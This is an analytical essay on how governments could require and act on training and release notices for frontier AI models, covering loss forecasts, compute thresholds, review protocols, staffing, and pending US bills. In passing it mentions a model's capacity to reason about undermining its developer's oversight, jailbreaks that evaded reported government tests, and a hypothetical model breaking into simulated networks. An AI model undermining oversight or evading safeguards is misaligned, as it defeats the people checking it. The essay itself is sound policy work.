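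Developers can do small trial runs first, but these can mislead too, because some training methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*).

The most recent evidence shows how quickly a trend can change. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the losses of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Extending the old trend for nine months from February would have given an expected fall of 0.017, while the new trend implies 0.117. The error of 0.10 is larger than the improvement from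 GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, to GPT-4, at about 0.91, according to figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

The size of the jump is uncertain. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that it is partly a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues that OpenAI had simply fixed its problems with larger runs and applied two years of research at once. If so, the company's plans would have given better warning than the public trend, which is a good reason for regulators to ask to see them.

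Even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, officials would have to guess at its particular abilities. OpenAI's models began producing major results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, but nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indexes of ability did not accelerate when the loss did, and that METR has only a tentative explanation for the discrepancy.

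Officials mainly want to know whether a model could break into a hospital's network or help someone make a pathogen. Lourie et al. and Zhang et al. studied general benchmarks, which cannot show this. A developer's forecast can therefore help an agency decide how closely to watch a run, but it is poor evidence that the model will be safe.

### Why one compute figure is not enough

After pretraining a model on large amounts of text, developers use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and carry out tasks. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect this stage. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement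 learning. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

Current thresholds count operations rather than loss, and California's includes later training. But if a developer uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations for pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the second stage adds only 10% to the total, although it might account for most of the model's new abilities. The developer could also repeat that stage a year later, long after the original notice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, addresses this with a separate threshold for training after the main run.

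In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 to measure how much improvements in each had reduced the computation needed. Better data made training about 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The ratio may differ for frontier models, but the result suggests that an agency can learn little from a compute figure without a description of the data.

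An agency could also ask for the loss, though a developer can manipulate it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but the three expect subtler ones.

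### From early warnings to approval

Reports filed on a fixed schedule can miss the moment when a model acquires a worrying ability. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) propose requiring a report whenever a developer's tests first reveal an early warning sign. They divide each dangerous ability into the simpler ones it depends on. For example, a model cannot reason about undermining its developer's oversight until it can reason that people can affect it.

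Pistillo and Stix would arrange these abilities in zones leading up to an agreed red line. Developers would report the abilities to a government AI safety institute, which would protect the information more strictly as a model approached the line. This has the clear advantage of relying on test results instead of forecasts. But the lowest zones include abilities as general as achieving goals, so nearly every new model would trigger a report. To avoid collecting notices it doesn't need, an agency would probably have to require reports only from a higher zone onward.

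*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a training notice might gradually become a permit. Companies would first tell the government about planned runs. As models became more dangerous, regulators could require a risk assessment, perhaps a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually, particular runs might need regulators' approval, as some rocket launches and high-risk biological experiments do. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also favours requiring a safety case before development begins. The draft treaty would go further, requiring written approval for large runs and allowing them to be paused if monitoring revealed worrying abilities.

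The best argument for approval before training is that some harm can occur before release. If a spy steals the weights, blocking the release later achieves little. But an agency that had to find a model safe before it existed would have to refuse nearly everyone or guess. It could reasonably judge the developer's security, testing plans and conditions for stopping. That would be more like permission to begin a drug trial than approval to sell the drug.

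A waiting period at this stage could also be expensive. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, or $144 million over 30 days. A developer that filed early and used the chips for other work during the wait would lose much less.

### Four notices for one model

A hypothetical developer plans to pretrain a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which takes about 58 days on 100,000 chips. Reinforcement learning follows in May and June, and the developer hopes to release the model on 1 September. The midpoint notice comes at the end of pretraining, when the loss is known but much of the later training can still change. The last column assumes that the law gives the agency the necessary powers.

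| Notice | What the developer reports | What the agency could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, 1 February | Training starts on 1 March. The model should program better than the last one but should not be able to attack a network by itself | Whether security and the conditions for pausing are adequate; which testers to reserve |
| Midpoint, 28 April | The loss is lower than forecast, and the model finds software flaws that its predecessor missed | Whether to require hacking tests during reinforcement learning and tighter limits on internet access |
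| Completion, 30 June | The model broke into a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. Staff want to use it for their own work | Whether the company may use the model internally, and with what restrictions |
| Before release, 1 August | New safeguards block most attempts at misuse, but testers still get round some of them | Whether to allow the launch, delay it or limit it to selected customers |

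The February forecast was wrong, but the notice still helped because the testers were ready when the midpoint results arrived. If the law had required only that first notice, the file would describe a fairly harmless programming assistant. If it had required only a notice at release, staff could have used the model for a month before officials heard of the break-ins.

The completion notice matters most here, because it contains the first strong evidence of danger. It has to arrive before staff start using the model widely, so a deadline of two weeks afterwards would be too late. If the developer later retrains the model to be better at hacking, it should file another notice.

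### Secrets, leaks and empty forms

Developers can fairly object that training notices contain trade secrets. Dates and compute figures could help a competitor estimate a rival's costs and time its own launch. Belfield proposes giving sensitive details only to the government and publishing a shorter version. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses would help competitors but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. That was one company's choice about one measure, so it doesn't show that compulsory disclosure would do little harm to every developer. Developers may also have less sympathetic reasons for secrecy, since a description of their data could help copyright holders sue them.

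Confidential notices create a different danger, because anyone who stole them from the agency could learn where every developer trains its models and how it protects them. Belfield replies that clusters are becoming too large to hide and that their power supplies are often visible by satellite. This is a good answer about location, but it doesn't address security weaknesses. An agency could inspect those on site and keep the details out of the notice.

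A developer could also fill in the form without disclosing anything useful, for example by writing that it expects "no significant new risks" every time. Some false statements are easy to catch. If the developer in the example reported the same chips and operations but only 20 days of training, the figures could not all be right. Belfield suggests comparing the dates, computation, data and expected abilities in this way. A vague forecast of abilities is harder to challenge. An agency could still compare each developer's past forecasts with its later test results and question developers whose forecasts were repeatedly too low.

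New companies might find the paperwork harder than established ones do. Belfield thinks the burden is small because developers already have the information and only a few can afford frontier runs, which they do once or twice a year. That is probably right for a short notice, although a start-up may not yet have risk thresholds or outside testers to describe. Requiring approval would be a much greater burden on start-ups, because a start-up may have only one model, while a large company can work on others as it waits.

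## What does an agency need in order to act on an AI notice?

Researchers have described what AI developers should report in much more detail than what officials should do with the reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that details of training and deployment go only to government. Descriptions of safeguards and evidence of risks and harm, including near misses, would also go to independent experts and to other developers that file reports. The recipients would then decide on "appropriate technical, organizational, and policy responses", but the proposal sets no deadlines for officials and doesn't specify which measures they could take.

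Kolt and colleagues also say that a government recipient needs the ability to keep secrets, the expertise to understand the reports, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to do so impartially. A weakness in one of these can undermine the others. If an agency cannot protect a report on how a model's safeguards fail, for instance, developers have good reason to leave out the details.

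### A protocol for release notices

The table below sets out one possible protocol. It assumes that a law lets the agency demand information and restrict models, and that developers must wait up to 30 days before a release. The deadlines are illustrative and run from the day of filing.

| Step | Who acts | By when | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | A duty officer checks that the notice is complete | Day 2 | The notice counts as complete |
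| Sorting | Two technical staff clear the model as routine or send it to full review | Day 5 | The model goes to full review |
| Information demand | The case leader sends questions, and the clock stops if the developer takes more than 5 days to answer | Day 8 | Testers work with the original notice |
| Testing | Agency testers, joined by cleared specialists in weapons or hacking | Day 26 | The director extends the review once, by up to 30 days and with written reasons, or the case goes to a decision on the existing evidence |
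| Decision | A named senior official applies a published standard and picks a measure | Day 30, or the end of the extension | A closed model may go to vetted customers only; open weights stay unpublished |
| Escalation | The case leader alerts other agencies to an urgent danger | Within 24 hours of finding it | The alert goes automatically to a deputy |
| Reasons and appeal | The official explains the decision in writing, and an independent panel hears any appeal | Reasons with the decision; appeal within 14 days | The restriction lapses unless a court extends it |
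| Follow-up | The case leader compares the model's actual use with the test results | 30 and 90 days after release | Any conditions expire after six months |

Most developers would wait five days rather than 30, because the agency can clear a routine model as soon as staff have sorted the notice. If a full review ran past its deadline, the developer could ask a court to order a decision, so officials could not keep a model off the general market indefinitely by not deciding.

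Sorting relies heavily on the developer's own tests. A notice would go to full review if the test results came close to a published danger threshold, if the model had a new kind of ability, or if the developer planned to publish the weights. This would give developers a reason to test gently. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose results may deter some of them from testing rigorously. The agency could reduce this problem by treating missing tests as grounds for full review, and by fully reviewing a random 10% of the notices that look routine.

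The agency's own tests need a lot of computing, because a few attempts provide little evidence. Suppose a model tries ten times to break into a simulated company network and fails every time. Its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, since a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. After 100 failures the same calculation gives 3%, and after 300 it gives 1%. These figures also assume that the testers got the model to perform as well as it can, and a criminal with months to experiment might get better results.

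Officials also need a standard to compare the results with. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill, defines acceptable safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is a sensible goal, but two honest officials could estimate the risk very differently. A published threshold, such as a maximum success rate on simulated break-ins, is easier to apply and predict, although it may miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. The agency can publish the threshold and keep the test questions secret. The Trump administration has published neither for its own reviews. Five Democratic senators complained about opaque standards in August (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026), and Democrats were still pressing the White House for its AI framework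 in October (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026).

The available measures should run from mild to severe. An official could ask the developer further questions, set conditions such as better monitoring, delay the release by a fixed number of days, restrict the model to certain users, or withdraw it. Choosing the mildest measure that meets the standard would usually avoid a sudden shutdown like the one in June.

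Written reasons and appeals are also the main protection against political misuse. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) suspect in *The Next Mythos Moments* that passing the government's improvised review depended at least as much on good relations with officials as on safety. This risk has since grown, because CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), may be losing some of its independence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Under the protocol, a president's staff could still press the official who decides, but that official would have to explain in writing any departure from the test results.

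### What the agencies have now

Leicht and Phillips-Robins say CAISI has the deepest AI expertise in the US government, but they judged in July 2026 that neither the government nor private testers were ready to evaluate models at scale before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, writes that the government already has classified intelligence, weapons experts and secure computers, but lacks usable arrangements for clearances and data sharing that would bring them into model testing. Good testers may therefore lack access to the intelligence they need to know what to look for.

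The events of June give a rough idea of how fast officials can carry out a review. CAISI checked Anthropic's new safeguards within the 18 days that the export controls lasted, and OpenAI waited 12 days for approval of GPT-5.6. These were urgent cases with the White House's full attention, so they are poor evidence of how fast officials could work through an ordinary queue. A quick review can also miss problems, just as the government apparently missed the jailbreak in its reported tests of Fable.

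Britain's AI Security Institute also helped test Fable's safeguards. But Kolt and colleagues say British access to models depends on developers' promises, so a developer that disliked the institute's findings might become less willing to cooperate. The EU's AI Office has much stronger legal authority, but nobody in Europe has to act on a notice by a set date.

To estimate how many notices an agency can handle, it helps to know how many testers are free in a typical week, how many of them hold clearances, and how long a test takes on the available computers. The agency's total staff and budget are an unreliable guide because many of its employees write standards or do research.

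### A staffing example

Suppose developers file 60 notices a year for releases, including major updates, and 24 of these need full review. A routine notice takes 5 staff-days. A full review takes 150 staff-days, or ten people for three working weeks. Each reviewer can spend 150 days a year on cases, after holidays, training and work on new tests. All of these figures are assumptions.

The year's work comes to (36 × 5) + (24 × 150) = 3,780 staff-days. An agency with 20 reviewers has 3,000 staff-days. If they handle the routine notices first, they can complete (3,000 − 180) ÷ 150 = 18.8 full reviews, which leaves about five unfinished. The silence rule determines what happens to those five models.

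| If the agency misses its deadline | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| The developer may release the model | About 5 models on the market without a full review | About 10 on the market without one |
| The developer must wait | About 5 models in the queue | About 10 in the queue, and over six months before staff reach a new notice |
| The developer may supply vetted customers only | About 5 models in limited release | About 10 in limited release |

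As with new chemicals, the shortage is hidden under the first rule and shows up as a queue under the second. Limited release is a compromise that works only for closed models, because a developer that gives weights to a few customers can't expect to control every copy.

The agency needs 26 reviewers to keep up. If each costs $400,000 a year, including overheads, the six extra reviewers cost $2.4 million a year. With only 20, the number of unfinished reviews grows much faster than the number of notices. If notices doubled, the number of full reviews left unfinished each year would rise from five to about 30.

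Even 26 reviewers could fall behind if several companies wanted to launch at once. They supply about 325 staff-days a month, and eight full reviews would need 1,200, or nearly four months' work. Training notices would help the agency predict busy months and book outside testers in advance.

### When is a delay worth its cost?

The delay caused by a review does some harm even if the review finds nothing. Let *D* be that harm, *p* the chance that the model is dangerous, *q* the chance that the review detects the danger and prevents the damage, and *L* the size of that damage. The delay is worthwhile if *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *D*.

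Suppose each week of delay costs $50 million in lost sales and lost benefits to customers, and a review catches half of dangerous models. Suppose also that a dangerous closed model does $1 billion of damage before officials have it withdrawn, and that the same model with open weights does $10 billion because nobody can withdraw the copies. The table shows the probability of danger above which the delay is expected to save more than it costs.

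| | One week's delay | Four weeks' delay |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 10% | 40% |
| Open weights | 1% | 4% |

On these figures, delaying every closed model by a month would be very wasteful, but the same delay would make sense for an open model with a modest chance of being dangerous. The calculation assumes that long reviews are no better than short ones at finding danger, which probably understates their value. It also assumes that withdrawing a closed model is effective, although thieves could steal the weights and rivals could train on the model's answers before officials acted.

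The value of a delay also depends on what people do with the time. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, companies such as Mozilla used a private version of Mythos to find and patch flaws in their software before attackers could exploit them, and a few weeks' head start might have been enough. Developing vaccines and stockpiling equipment for biological threats take much longer, so holding back a model for a month would do little to prepare a country for a new pathogen.

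Open models are also harder to test because users can remove the safeguards, so testers have to judge what the model can do without them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think this could set a prohibitively high bar for release. They want CAISI to develop suitable tests now, because officials without tests may ban the first open model that frightens them.

Opponents of review worry about losing ground to China. A delay of a few weeks seems unlikely to decide that competition, especially as Chinese companies often wait months for their own regulator's filing number. The worry is more serious for open models. If an American agency blocks one, people can download a comparable foreign model that the agency has never tested, and American developers lose users without anyone becoming safer. The agency should ask how much danger a model adds beyond that of models anyone can already download.

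### OpenAI's evaluation without a veto

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law requiring CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. Khan points out that under the plan CAISI could not block a model, and that a developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time. In the staffing example, about one in five of the models needing full review would be released without it. Even if CAISI finished on time and found a serious danger, the developer could still release the model.

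The deadline is useful because it stops a slow or hostile agency from holding a model back indefinitely. But Congress could keep the deadline and still let CAISI block a model before then, if it gives written reasons. Anthropic's plan, which followed eight days later, would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests.

OpenAI's plan relies instead on developers' liability for severe harms. A bad evaluation could be powerful evidence in a lawsuit, so many developers might take it seriously. But Khan notes that the plan states this liability as a single principle and leaves Congress to turn it into a workable standard.

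Khan also worries about capture, in which regulated companies come to control their regulator. CAISI would develop its tests with the developers, and an agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the technology best. Some cooperation is unavoidable while companies have most of the expertise, but public consultation on each change would at least let outsiders object. Khan adds that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

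The order in which the parts take effect also matters. The plan would override state laws. Khan warns that if it did so before CAISI had working tests, California's law would lose its force with no working replacement.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to whom developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights would count even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack if the models exceeded the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Office of Representative Trahan (2026) puts the maximum penalty for breaking the reporting rules at $1 million per violation per day.

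The Under Secretary would have to review every developer's report, but the bill sets no deadline for the review. It also has no waiting period, so a developer need only publish its report on a model by the time it releases the model.

Private verifiers licensed by the government would do much of the checking. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would each have to hire one. The verifier would report at least every six months. If it found that an earlier favourable assessment no longer held, it would have seven days to warn the government. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

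A developer that chooses its own verifier may look for a lenient one. The bill's safeguards against this are conflict-of-interest rules, the threat of losing the licence and a yearly GAO report on the verifiers' independence. Assigning verifiers to developers would be a more direct solution.

The bill's emergency powers come closest to a full response protocol. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An order would work as follows:

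1. The Secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it, and lasts at most 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, which the Secretary must hold and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to disclose the evidence and show that it is adequate.
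4. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making new findings.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington.

This is a great improvement on the June letter, because the developer would learn what it had done wrong and what would end the order. An order would also expire if officials neglected it. But courts could not review a provisional order until a final one was issued, except on constitutional grounds. A company could lose its product for up to 45 days before a judge examined the evidence, compared with 18 days for Anthropic's whole shutdown. Letting a judge hear urgent cases within a week would be a better safeguard against political misuse.

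The bill would also forbid officials from using any other law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This should discourage them from borrowing authority from other laws, but they could claim a different reason, such as the risk from foreign intelligence services cited in the June letter.

The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* complains that under the bill, the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. That criticism is largely right. The bill uses the same thresholds for a catastrophe as California's law, including more than $1 billion in damage. If a model seemed likely to help hackers do $200 million of damage, the Under Secretary could order another assessment but could not delay the release or attach conditions to it.

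Two smaller provisions would weaken the agency further. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained with less computation than the threshold would stay outside the law. Developers' fees would cover only the cost of running a register of developers. The bill authorises no other money, so Congress would have to provide separate funding for the people who read the incident reports.

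### Bills in the Senate

Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act, from July 2026, would give officials access to every frontier model before its release. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), developers would have to send the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. The text from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) defines a frontier model by its performance at dangerous tasks rather than by computation. This definition would include small but capable models, though a developer might not know whether the law covers its model until it has run the tests.

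The bill covers intake and testing well but provides for little beyond them. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* explains that developers would need no approval and would not have to fix problems that testers found. The NSA would only share guidance to inform voluntary action. A collection of every frontier developer's weights would also be a very attractive target for spies, so the NSA would need exceptional security. Testing models on the developers' secure computers would avoid some of that risk.

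On 29 September Warner tried to pass another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent, which avoids a recorded vote but lets any senator block the bill. Ted Cruz blocked it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Earlier that month John Kennedy had tried the same procedure for his AI Emergency Button Act and also failed (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). These objections don't show how a majority would have voted.

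Senate negotiators had also been working on a broader draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would have overridden state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations supported binding standards and compulsory independent evaluations. They also wanted states to keep the right to go further, which would be hard to reconcile with the draft's override of state laws. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. House Speaker Mike Johnson was meanwhile promising "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat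 role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill would give the testing job to the Energy Department. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes a compulsory programme that must start within 90 days of enactment, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Developers would find those fines hard to ignore, but 90 days is very little time to hire testers and agree on methods, and without them the programme would start with a backlog.

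### Approval on the FDA model

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, went further than most of these bills. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, he called for a system like the FDA's, in which developers would have to prove a model safe before releasing it. Its main attraction is that the burden of proof would fall on the company, which knows most about the model. If an overworked agency missed a deadline, a dangerous model would not be released by default.

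But approval would need far more staff. In the example above, all 60 notices would need full review, which would take 9,000 staff-days, or a year's work for 60 reviewers. With 20 reviewers, the agency would finish 20 reviews in the first year and leave 40 developers waiting. Large companies could survive the wait more easily than a start-up with a single product.

It is also unclear what a developer would have to prove. A drug trial tests a particular use in a defined group of patients, while people use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks and its developer may update it within weeks. Khan notes that there is still no accepted way to measure the risk of losing control of a model, or how much AI is speeding up its own development. An agency that had to certify safety without such measures might refuse nearly everything, or it might answer an easier question instead, as FDA did when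 it compared new medical devices with old ones.

Approval before release would also miss harm from models that companies use only internally, a gap that Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider serious. A law could cover internal use as well, but then the agency would have even more models to approve.

A narrower rule would require approval only for models that cross a published danger threshold and for open-weight models that come close to one. If six of the 60 notices fell into this group, reviewing them would take 900 staff-days, and an agency with 20 reviewers could do them first.
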